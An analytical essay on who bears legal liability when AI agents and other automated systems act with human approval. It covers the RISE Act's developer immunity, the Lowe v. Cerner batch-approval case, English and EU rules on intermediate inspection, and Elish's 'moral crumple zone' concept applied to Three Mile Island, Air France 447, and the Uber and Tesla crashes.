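Suppose a certified public accountant uses an agent to prepare and file tax returns. The agent leaves a restaurant owner's rental income out of a return, although the figures were in the documents it received. The accountant confirms the return when the agent asks, and the agent files it. The mistake costs the owner $40,000 in penalties, interest and professional fees. Assume that the developer was negligent but not reckless and met every disclosure condition, and that state law would compensate a purely financial loss.

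In one version, the accountant spends forty minutes checking the return against the documents, corrects two mistakes and misses a third. The accountant has clearly exercised professional judgment, so the developer is immune. The owner can sue the accountant, but malpractice requires carelessness, and a careful accountant can still miss a mistake. If the jury finds that the accountant took reasonable care, the owner recovers nothing from anyone.

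In the other version, the accountant confirms sixty returns in four minutes without opening any of them. The developer's immunity then depends on the definition of a learned professional. A learned professional has specialised training, a licence and a duty of care to clients, and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools, including artificial intelligence products". The accountant exercised no such judgment on this return. If the definition requires it on each occasion, no learned professional used the product here, and the developer loses its immunity. The developer keeps its immunity if the definition describes professional status, because the accountant still had that status despite the lapse.

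The grammar gives the status reading some support. The other three parts of the definition describe lasting facts about a person, and "exercises" could likewise describe how someone normally works. But courts try to give every clause of a statute some effect, and a clause about judgment "when using tools" adds little if holding a licence and owing a duty of care already satisfy it. The sponsor's explanation also supports the conduct reading. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office complained that developers face legal risk "even when their tools are used responsibly" by licensed professionals, and confirming sixty returns without reading them is not responsible use. VentureBeat noted that a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without vetting it would remain liable to clients, but that is true on either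 reading and does not settle whether the developer would be liable too.

The conduct reading seems somewhat better, but it leaves courts with hard cases. An accountant might read ten returns out of sixty, or check only the entries that the agent marked as doubtful. An unlicensed assistant might click "confirm" on the accountant's behalf. The bill sets no minimum amount of attention. H.R. 9734, a House bill on Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans within Medicare, is more specific. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it would stop those plans from refusing advance approval of treatment on the basis of AI output unless a physician reviews the decision and attests to having exercised independent medical judgment. That ties the judgment to a particular decision, although a busy physician could still tick the attestation box without careful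 review.

The table shows who would pay under several liability. It assumes that a jury would put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the accountant when the accountant approved without reading, and that the accountant who checked carefully was not at fault.

| Approval and rule | Developer pays | Accountant pays | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check, existing law | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
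| Careful check, RISE Act | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Unread approval, existing law | $24,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| Unread approval, RISE Act, immunity lost | $24,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| Unread approval, RISE Act, immunity kept | $0 | $16,000 to $40,000 | $0 to $24,000 |

The last row gives a range because some states let a jury assign a share of fault to someone the plaintiff cannot sue. In those states the accountant would still owe only $16,000, and the owner would lose the rest.

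On the conduct reading, the owner would be better off if the accountant had been careless, since only then could the owner hold the developer liable. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer gains by showing that the accountant was careless, because that raises the accountant's share of the liability. On the conduct reading of the RISE Act, the developer would instead have to show that the accountant had been careful, which the accountant would also argue when defending a malpractice claim. A developer that expected such a trial would have good reason to build an approval step that people read, for example by showing each figure beside its source document and recording whether the accountant opened that document. The status reading would remove most of that incentive.

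### Immunity and the duty to warn

The learned-intermediary doctrine allows design claims, but the RISE Act would bar them unless the developer had been reckless. Under the Act, the restaurant owner could not argue that a competent developer would have made the agent compare the return with the source documents before filing it.

The bill's disclosure rules are stricter than the common law in some ways and looser in others. They require developers to publish the system prompt, while drug makers do not have to publish anything similar to satisfy the doctrine. Publication lets researchers, journalists and clients examine a product that only professionals may use. But the bill's documentation has to cover only "known" limitations, whereas a court applying the doctrine asks whether the warning covered foreseeable risks. A developer that tested less might therefore have less to disclose. The model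 card also has to be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a thin one might be enough if the whole industry published thin ones.

Public disclosure also does little to help the person approving an agent's action. An accountant reviewing a tax return needs to know if the agent that prepared it tends to miss rental income. The developer might disclose this deep in the general documentation, but the bill would not require it to repeat the warning in the approval prompt. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that one reason for the learned-intermediary doctrine, the difficulty of warning patients directly, does not apply to generative AI in clinics. Developers can warn the professionals who use their products even more easily than they can warn patients.

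The RISE Act also lacks the doctrine's condition that the professional be able to reduce the risk. The closest equivalent, the clause about independent judgment, covers whether the professional used judgment but not whether judgment could have caught the error. The developer of the pneumonia software would be immune even if nothing in the image revealed the error, which would make the radiologist's approval nominal. This seems to be the bill's most serious flaw, and better documentation would fix it only where the developer could describe the failure in terms a radiologist could use.

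### The bargain and who pays for it

Senator Lummis denied that the bill was "blanket immunity". Developers would get protection in exchange for disclosure, and licensed professionals would remain "ultimately responsible" for their advice. Her office added that differing state rules create uncertainty and discourage investment in AI for professionals. The argument has some merit because professionals choose their tools, usually know the client's affairs better than the developer does, and often carry malpractice insurance. They can also use a published list of the agent's failures to decide which jobs not to give it.

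Some people who worry about AI risk liked the bill for its transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wrote in an X post reported by VentureBeat that the group had advised Lummis's office on the draft and "tentatively" endorsed it. Kokotajlo's reservations were that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, that 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and that firms might redact too much. The option to keep a specification secret limits what the public would gain, since the companies with the most to hide might prefer to go without immunity.

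Professionals have reason to object, because the bill would remove a defendant who might share the cost of a judgment with them. Their duty of care would stay the same, as VentureBeat observed. An accountant who had to pay the full $40,000 could presumably no longer seek contribution from a negligent developer. Malpractice insurers might then charge more, and professionals would pass some of the increase on to clients.

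Doctors made a similar complaint before Lummis introduced the bill. AAPM's *AMA President Criticizes Federal Efforts to Hold Doctors Liable for AI Shortfalls* (2023) reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected to a different federal effort to make physicians liable for harm from their use of algorithms.

The sponsor's argument is most persuasive for professionals who have the time to check an AI system's output and the authority to reject it. An employed doctor may lack both the time and the authority. Senator Edward Markey's Right to Override Act, which Steptoe also lists, would protect health-care workers who overrule an AI system's output. The RISE Act has no such protection and sets no conditions for employers, although they often decide how many approvals a professional handles in a day.

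### Status in December 2026

The bill has made almost no progress. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, shows no cosponsors and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on introduction. Steptoe, a law firm, still listed it as "Introduced" on August 3, 2026, and no later action appears to have made the news by early December. The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Lummis will not be there to reintroduce it because she is leaving the Senate after one term, according to Roll Call's *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026* (2025). An unrelated "RISE Act", S. 3589, reached the Senate calendar in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

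No direct federal successor seems to have appeared, and most of the newer proposals would expose developers to more liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary, courts also could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit that liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that, like Lummis's bill, would override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies rather than grant immunity.

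Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, drafted a more modest alternative, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would have courts consider who had "material control", meaning the practical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. The draft creates no immunity and no presumption either way. An accountant who could only press "confirm" or "cancel" would have a good argument that the developer had more control.

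The closest state parallel to the RISE Act is Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published safety documents and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. It would not require a professional user or any human approval. PPC Land reported that OpenAI backed the bill. A critic named Gurevich said it would reduce liability to "compliance rituals". The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page (2026).

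Other states have considered very different rules. According to *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a Missouri bill would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm from an AI system. That could put more of the loss on the accountant than the RISE Act would, without requiring the developer to disclose anything in return. The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), a House bill, would instead let people sue developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. Steptoe's state tracker (2026) listed laws on AI developers that Illinois, New York and Virginia had enacted by August, and none of them shields developers as the RISE Act would.

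## The surgeon who signed thirty orders at once: Lowe v. Cerner

Courts apply ordinary negligence law to software that requires a professional's approval. The closest American case to an agent's "approve all" button began in a Virginia hospital in 2016 and involved no AI. A surgeon signed thirty orders at once, one of which had the wrong start time, and the patient suffered brain damage. In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit sent the claim against the software's maker to trial and held that a jury could find the group approval itself to be a design defect.

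### Two screens, two start times

On April 5, 2016, Dr. Alexandria Booth removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. Booth wanted "continuous pulse oximetry" for him overnight. This usually means a finger sensor that measures oxygen in the blood, with an alarm that alerts the staff and wakes the patient if the level drops too far.

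Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software that the hospital had bought from Cerner. The entry screen filled in the current date and time as the start. Booth then chose "daily" from the frequency menu and "once" from the recurrence menu. Choosing "once" moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, a default that the hospital had based on when its pharmacy filled medication orders, but the entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m. Cerner had hard-coded that display, and the hospital could not change it.

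The order then went to a list of unsigned orders for approval, and nothing on the list took effect until the doctor signed. The list held thirty orders for Taylor. The oxygen order came last, with the true start time beside it. But the software displayed the details of only the first few orders, and a doctor had to scroll across several screens to check the rest. Booth signed the whole list without scrolling, which the software allowed. She had been a surgeon for 16 years and had used Cerner's software for several. She testified that she did not see the 10:00 start and did not expect the time to change from one screen to the next.

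Taylor spent the night without the monitor. Nurses found his vital signs normal at 5:01 a.m. and missed the check due around 9:00. Booth found him unresponsive at about 10:30. Lack of oxygen had damaged his brain, and he can no longer walk or bathe on his own. Both sides accepted that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer and sought $50 million from Cerner. The judge ruled for Cerner in 2020 without a trial. According to Yeary on the Drug & Device Law blog, the judge blamed any defect on the hospital's settings and noted that staff could review and confirm orders before entering them. An AI developer would make a similar argument about a permission prompt.

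### The approval step as part of the product

Judge Keenan, writing for two of the three appeal judges, overturned that decision. In Virginia, a plaintiff can show that a design was defective by pointing to government standards, industry standards or the reasonable expectations of consumers. Cerner's software had federal certification for its "safety-enhanced design". The majority held that the certification did not settle the matter, because Lowe relied on industry standards and consumers' reasonable expectations.

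Lowe's experts took their industry standards from published work on usability. Ross Koppel, a professor of biomedical informatics, used a federal protocol for testing health-record software. The protocol lists "Inadequate Feedback About Automation" among the root causes of users' errors, and Koppel thought the entry screen was an example because the software changed the start time without telling the doctor. Peter Elkin, a physician in the same field, used a standard from HIMSS, a nonprofit that promotes information technology in health care. It requires software to be forgiving, by cautioning users about likely errors and helping them recover. Elkin considered the software defective because its default start time differed from the time of entry and because it let a doctor approve numerous orders without reviewing them.

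The majority held that a jury could accept both. Cerner had argued that Booth could have caught the error on the list. But Cerner had also designed the list, and Koppel called stacking thirty orders so that most stayed out of sight "an abrogation of design responsibility". A developer that cites its approval step as a safeguard therefore gives the jury reason to examine how well that step works.

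This does not make every "approve all" button defective. Lowe's evidence concerned a particular list, which hid most of the details and did not mark the one start time the software had changed. If Cerner had put that order at the top with the note "start moved to tomorrow", Lowe would have had a much weaker claim, even if Booth had still signed everything at once.

Under Virginia law, consumer expectations depend on what users in general reasonably expect, so one surgeon's surprise was not enough. Koppel cited research on a similar ordering system, in which a "daily" dose defaulted to 8:00 a.m. even if the doctor ordered it in mid-afternoon. Booth added that a competitor's software at another medical centre had never caused her this problem. Similar evidence would be easy to find for AI agents. If most coding agents request separate approval before deleting anything, users will come to rely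 on that, and an agent that puts a deletion in a list where it is easy to miss will look worse by comparison.

The failure-to-warn claim depended on a 2009 complaint. A physician at another hospital had told Cerner that its software overrode the intended start time of a medicine, so the patient did not receive it until the next day. Cerner responded by showing the start time in a brighter colour at that hospital. The trial judge had treated the complaint as a request about fonts. The majority thought the complaint gave Cerner notice that its software could override a doctor's order without the doctor noticing. They also thought a jury could find that a warning would have led Booth to correct the time.

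In a footnote limiting this part of the ruling, the majority found the evidence insufficient for a warning claim based only on the layout of the unsigned list. It gave no reason, but Virginia law does not require a maker to warn of obvious dangers, and doctors who sign thirty orders without opening them presumably know they have not read them. For an agent's developer, this makes batch approval mainly a question of design. A line above the button saying "please review all actions carefully" would do little to answer the complaint that the screen made careful review difficult.

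### Several causes, and who must prove what

The trial judge had also faulted Lowe's experts for not ruling out the hospital, the surgeon and the nurses as causes of the injury. The majority held that Virginia law does not require this, because it holds liable everyone whose negligence was a proximate cause of the injury. Lowe had to show only that Cerner's negligence was a necessary part of what happened.

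Cerner could still argue that someone else's negligence was a superseding cause, but it would have the burden of proof. Virginia's test is stricter than the Restatement's list of considerations. Cerner would have to show that another person's negligence caused the injury without Cerner's negligence contributing "in the slightest degree". An act that Cerner's negligence set in motion cannot be a superseding cause. If Booth signed because the entry screen had shown her the wrong time, her signature can hardly have superseded the fault in the screen.

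### Judge Wilkinson's dissent

Judge Wilkinson would have ended the case. The software had displayed the correct start time on the summary screen, but Booth didn't notice it. Staff throughout the hospital had used the same software to place orders for six years without mishap. Booth said that none of the options in one field made sense to her and that wording on the summary screen had worried her, but she signed the full list anyway.

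Wilkinson put even more weight on what the hospital staff did. Taylor's anesthesiologist had separately ordered the same monitoring in a handwritten note, but nobody carried it out. Booth had also ordered a check of Taylor's vital signs every four hours, but the staff let five and a half hours pass without one. Nobody queried the delayed start, although it conflicted with two of Booth's other orders about Taylor's oxygen. Since the staff failed to act on one order for the monitor, they might also have failed to act on a correctly timed one. In that case, Taylor would have been injured whatever the software did, and Cerner's design would not even be a factual cause. Wilkinson agreed that Lowe did not have to rule out every other cause, but insisted that Cerner's negligence must first pass the "but for" test.

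He also thought the alleged defects were minor. The law requires a product to be reasonably safe, not the safest possible, and he did not think one accident in six years of frequent use suggested that this one was dangerous. He believed Lowe had sued Cerner because it could pay. He feared that jurors would decide out of sympathy for Taylor, that manufacturers would settle weak cases to avoid that risk, and that some would hold back products that make patients safer. At the least, he would have let the trial judge reconsider the case under the correct rule on causation and decide whether the experts' evidence was admissible before any trial.

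Boranian, the defence lawyer who criticised *Himes*, shared several of these doubts. He pointed out that programmers can always add another feature, so an expert can always describe safer software. He also asked why a usability standard that Cerner had not adopted should displace the certification criteria it had met.

The majority never fully answered Wilkinson's point about the anesthesiologist's order. It held that a jury could infer that monitoring would have begun at once if Booth had known about the changed time. A jury might well distinguish a handwritten note, which may never have reached the ward, from an order in the system that nurses worked from. The wrong time may also have made the other mistakes more likely, since a nurse who saw monitoring was due at 10:00 might have assumed the doctors wanted it then. Lowe would have to prove this at trial, and could fail.

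The six years without mishap are weaker evidence than they seem, because a delayed order does harm only if the patient gets into trouble before it starts. The same mistake could have happened many times without anyone noticing. Yeary mentions that the hospital did not report even Taylor's injury to Cerner. The developer of an AI agent could have better evidence than a count of complaints if its logs record how often people undo an action shortly after approving it.

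### What the ruling left open

The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels or trial judges in the circuit. It does not bind Virginia's courts either, although the case turned on Virginia law. The majority had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Lowe, so it did not find that the software was defective. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) overstates the result when it reports that the court upheld the claim of a defective interface.

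Several of Cerner's defences survived. The majority expressed no opinion on whether the experts' evidence was admissible. The trial judge had refused, without giving reasons, to stop Cerner from arguing superseding cause, and the majority set that refusal aside and allowed Lowe to ask again. Cerner could also try to show that the hospital was a sophisticated user that knew the dangers and should have protected its own staff. Suppliers of bulk sand and asbestos make a related argument about their buyers.

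Nobody in the case disputed that the software was a product. Other defendants may, because courts are reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

It is unclear how the case ended. In January 2025, *Liability Risk For AI In Medical Devices Demands Greater Care* (Kaplan and Pallier) reported that no court had entered a final judgment. Since then, no verdict against Cerner or settlement with it seems to have become public, though companies often settle such claims confidentially.

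Kaplan and Pallier also describe a case that went the other way. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), a clinic used HeartWise's program to process a man's heart tests, and the program reported his results as normal. Several days later he died of a congenital heart defect. Alabama's Supreme Court ruled for HeartWise on negligence because its licence agreement with the clinic left clinical judgment and final decisions to the physicians, but the court revived a fraud claim. An AI developer would much prefer the negligence reasoning, under which a contract between two businesses can decide who was responsible to a patient who never signed it. But an agreement that gives doctors the final decision does not show that the software gave them a fair chance to make it, which is the issue Lowe's evidence addressed.

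### Intermediate examination in English law

The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. They were thinking of goods that reach the consumer as they left the factory, with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Lord Atkin framed the question as one about defects that neither the distributor nor the consumer could discover by inspection. Lord Macmillan suggested that the maker's responsibility might cease where someone in between has "the means and opportunity" to examine the product. On a literal reading, that would excuse the developer of any AI agent with a human approval step.

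Later courts rejected the literal reading. The Court of Appeal reviewed their decisions in *Pearson Education Ltd v Charter Partnership Ltd* (2007), reprinted in Estates Gazette. In *Clay v Crump* (1964), an architect told demolition contractors that they could leave a wall standing if it was safe. The architect did not inspect it, and neither the contractors nor the builders who followed them noticed that it was dangerous. The wall fell on a workman, and the architect, contractors and builders were all liable. The judges thought that an architect should not escape liability for neglecting a duty just because someone else neglected it too.

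In the Australian case *Voli v Inglewood Shire Council* (1963), an architect specified floor joists that were too weak for a public building. The council formally approved the plans, although its own by-laws required larger joists, and the floor later collapsed and injured a man. The architect argued that the council should have found the mistake. Australia's highest court accepted that a failed inspection can sometimes relieve the person who made the original mistake of liability, but held that the architect did not escape liability merely because the council could have prevented the accident.

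Lord Lowry gave the most useful test in *McIlveen v Charlesworth Developments* (1982), a Northern Irish case about a pushchair that collapsed. Harm stops being foreseeable only if an inspection is certain to happen, will reveal the defect, and will be made by someone who appreciates the danger. A possible or even probable inspection does not end the maker's duty. Cerner's list would meet the first condition only in form, because the software required a signature but did not require anyone to look at each order.

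One modern decision, *Baxall v Sheard Walshaw* (2002), is more favourable to designers. Architects had left overflows out of a roof's drainage system. The tenants' surveyors should have noticed before the tenants moved in, but did not, and the building flooded twice. The Court of Appeal held that the architects were not liable. It said that where a claimant has a reasonable opportunity to discover a defect, the designer usually owes no duty, or else the failure to discover it breaks the chain of causation.

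*Pearson* also concerned a roof. Architects had specified drainage for 75 mm of rain an hour instead of the 150 mm required. The warehouse flooded in 1994. An engineer working for the insurers' loss adjusters identified the fault, but nobody told the occupier. The warehouse flooded again in 2002, ruining books worth £2.1 million. The architects argued that the engineer's discovery had ended their responsibility. The court disagreed, because the later owner of the books neither knew nor ought to have known about the fault.

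The judges also criticised *Baxall*. They doubted that it was fair to excuse one professional's mistake because another should have caught it. They also saw no obvious reason why claimants who fail to protect themselves should lose everything when a court could reduce their damages for contributory negligence, which works much like comparative fault in most American states. *Donoghue* predates the statutes that allow courts to divide a loss this way. But the court did not overrule *Baxall*. CMS Law-Now's *Professional indemnity* (2007) interprets the judgment as favouring reduced damages without formally deciding the point, and questions whether a claimant who hired a careless surveyor would count as careless.

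### Article 13 of the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) has a more definite rule. It covers software as well as physical goods, and an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that also helped cause the damage does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person, though the maker can still seek a contribution from the third party under national law. A court may reduce or remove the maker's liability if the injured person, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault.

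If the directive had governed Taylor's case, Booth's signature and the nurses' lapses would not have reduced what Cerner owed him, because Taylor had done nothing wrong. Cerner would still have won if the software was not defective, or if the staff would have left him unmonitored even without the defect. Article 13 applies only where the defect was one of the causes, so it would not rule out Wilkinson's main objection.

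The European rule on third parties is similar to one in the 1985 directive that Directive 2024/2853 replaces. The main change for developers is that the new directive expressly treats software as a product. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers damage to natural persons and excludes property used only for business, data used professionally and purely financial losses. The bakery with the deleted order records and the restaurant owner with the tax penalties would both need another basis for their claims, such as contract or negligence, which the directive leaves to national law.

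The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026. The original cutoff was December 9, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May to cover products launched on December 9 itself. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules, at least until an update changes it enough to make it a new product.

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, people there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. States may not adopt stricter or laxer rules on the points it covers, but their courts will still have to decide how much a careless click should cost the person who made it.

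### Thirty actions and one button

Suppose a flat owner is going away for the winter and asks an AI agent to prepare the flat, including lowering the heating to 8°C. The agent prepares thirty actions. Its summary at the top of the screen reads "heating lowered". The list below shows only the first four actions unless the owner scrolls down. The thirtieth reads "thermostat mode: off". The owner presses "approve all" and leaves. In January the pipes freeze and burst, ruining the owner's furniture and the downstairs neighbour's.

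The developer blames the owner's click for both losses. The table covers the case where the agent was defective, its developer was negligent, both people were private individuals, and the owner was careless to approve the list unread.

| Rule | Neighbour's claim against the developer | Owner's claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia law, as in *Lowe* | Succeeds in full, unless the developer proves that the click was the sole proximate cause | Negligence claim fails, because Virginia still applies contributory negligence |
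| English negligence law | Succeeds in full, and the developer can seek a contribution from the owner | Reduced if a court follows the reasoning in *Pearson*, but may fail under *Baxall* |
| EU directive | Succeeds in full, and the developer can seek a contribution from the owner if national law allows it | Reduced or refused, depending on the owner's fault |

None of these rules allows an approver's ordinary carelessness to reduce a bystander's compensation, so the neighbour would be protected under all of them. The developer would have particular difficulty avoiding liability in Virginia, because its negligence helped cause the owner's approval. Its summary had told the owner that the heating was merely lower, just as Cerner's entry screen had shown Booth an immediate start.

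The owner is in a much weaker position, and *Baxall* shows why a court might refuse the claim altogether. The owner had a reason and an opportunity to check, and the list was accurate. The owner could argue, however, that relying on a summary is not careless when the developer wrote the software that produced it. If that argument succeeded, even Virginia's rule would not bar the claim. Someone who pays for an agent to save time can hardly be expected to redo all of its work, but checking one line about the heating before a winter away is not much to ask.

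The results could be different if the developer had designed the agent to ask about the thermostat separately from the rest of the list, "Turn the heating off completely until March? Your pipes may freeze." An owner who pressed "yes" would have understood the action and the danger. In Virginia the neighbour would struggle to show that this approval step fell below industry standards or users' expectations, and in England the developer could argue that Lord Lowry's three conditions were met. Under the directive the developer could argue that an agent with this safeguard was not defective, even though it had misread the original request. If these arguments succeeded, the neighbour would have to recover the loss from the owner.

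## Operators blamed for automation: the moral crumple zone

A court may take years to decide how much an approver's carelessness matters, but the public usually blames someone much sooner, often the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what the system did. Blaming the operator protects the technology, which still looks sound because the fault seems to be the person's.

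### From autopilot lawsuits to a general claim

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a 2015 working paper by Elish and Tim Hwang, had already traced the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. Autopilots gradually took over most of the flying, which spread control to engineers and software, but a federal rule still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and American courts have consistently upheld it. The 2019 article extends this argument to a nuclear plant and self-driving cars, and to news coverage as well as court cases. It opens with a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, but the concept predates the crash, since an early version, Elish (2016), was online two years before.

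The article argues that official statements, news coverage and system design all tend to push blame towards the operator, and that this is often unfair because designers, managers and regulators had as much control or more. Blame can shift this way without anyone planning it. For example, regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then takes over badly, only the pilot has failed under the rules.

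Elish supports these claims with histories of a few accidents, which she compares with headlines and official reports. These cases are good evidence that blame can move in this way, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because Elish chose well-known accidents and did not count a representative sample of coverage. She says she is studying cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. But she expects these perceptions to influence the law through accident reports, and she points out that people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights. The programmer who clicked "allow" and lost their own project might not think of suing the developer.

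### What the operators could see

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but failed to close, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water could not get in because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

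The operators faced a mass of alarms and had no direct reading of how much cooling water there was. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. An Associated Press story in May reported that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems and called for better control-room design, but it still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running,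 and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, is a harder case. An Airbus computer normally refuses any command that would make the plane stall, or lose lift from its wings. On this flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot and the stall protection switched off. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick and raised the nose, but a pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall. The other pilot tried to push forward, but neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls.

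The stall warning then misled them. Once the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed a combination of the frozen sensors, the feedback the crew got from the aircraft, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned further down in its story that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not on this plane.

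Elish accepts that the Air France pilots, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, had enough information to prevent the accident. But she argues that the system had left them badly prepared. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbus planes, where they watched the controls more than they used them. When Airbus introduced its first airliner of this kind in the 1980s, an aviation expert told a newspaper that the computers would protect the plane from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

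The concept does not apply to every accident. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The New York Times blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents.

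Operators are therefore most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when they appear to have had a chance to stop it. An approval step always creates that appearance, because it records who could have pressed "no" and when. Anyone can read that record on the day of the accident, but it may take months to learn why the agent proposed the action and whether the approval prompt made its effects clear.

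In 2015 Tesla proposed that a car driving itself would change lanes only after the driver approved by using the turn signal. That year Elon Musk said that drivers using Tesla's steering software could almost take their hands off the wheel, but could not abdicate responsibility. Google's engineers decided that they could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in a difficult moment, so they stopped designing cars that depended on such handovers.

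### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, television stations were repeating a video that showed Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Elish quotes the Tempe police chief, who told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault but would not rule out charges against Vasquez.

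The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found serious faults in Uber's software in its final report, published in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that it would not brake hard for false alarms. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking.

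The board nevertheless named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its test drivers, and failure to guard against the complacency that automation produces. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. The board also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

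In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and gave almost no explanation. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This result fits Elish's concept fairly well. The investigators described failures throughout a company, but the courts convicted one employee. Uber did not escape all responsibility, because it settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Criminal law also explains part of the result, because a court cannot find a company 60% guilty, and a prosecutor can much more easily prove that one driver looked at a phone than that a weak safety culture amounted to a crime.

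### A distracted driver and Autopilot

A civil jury, which can divide fault, considered a similar lapse in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

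Before McGee could use the steering feature for the first time, he had to agree on the touchscreen to pay close attention and be ready to take over. This one-time agreement covered his later use of the feature and assigned him responsibility for supervising the car, and Tesla emphasized it. Before the trial, the company said that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that "a distracted driver" had caused it (Fortune, 2025).

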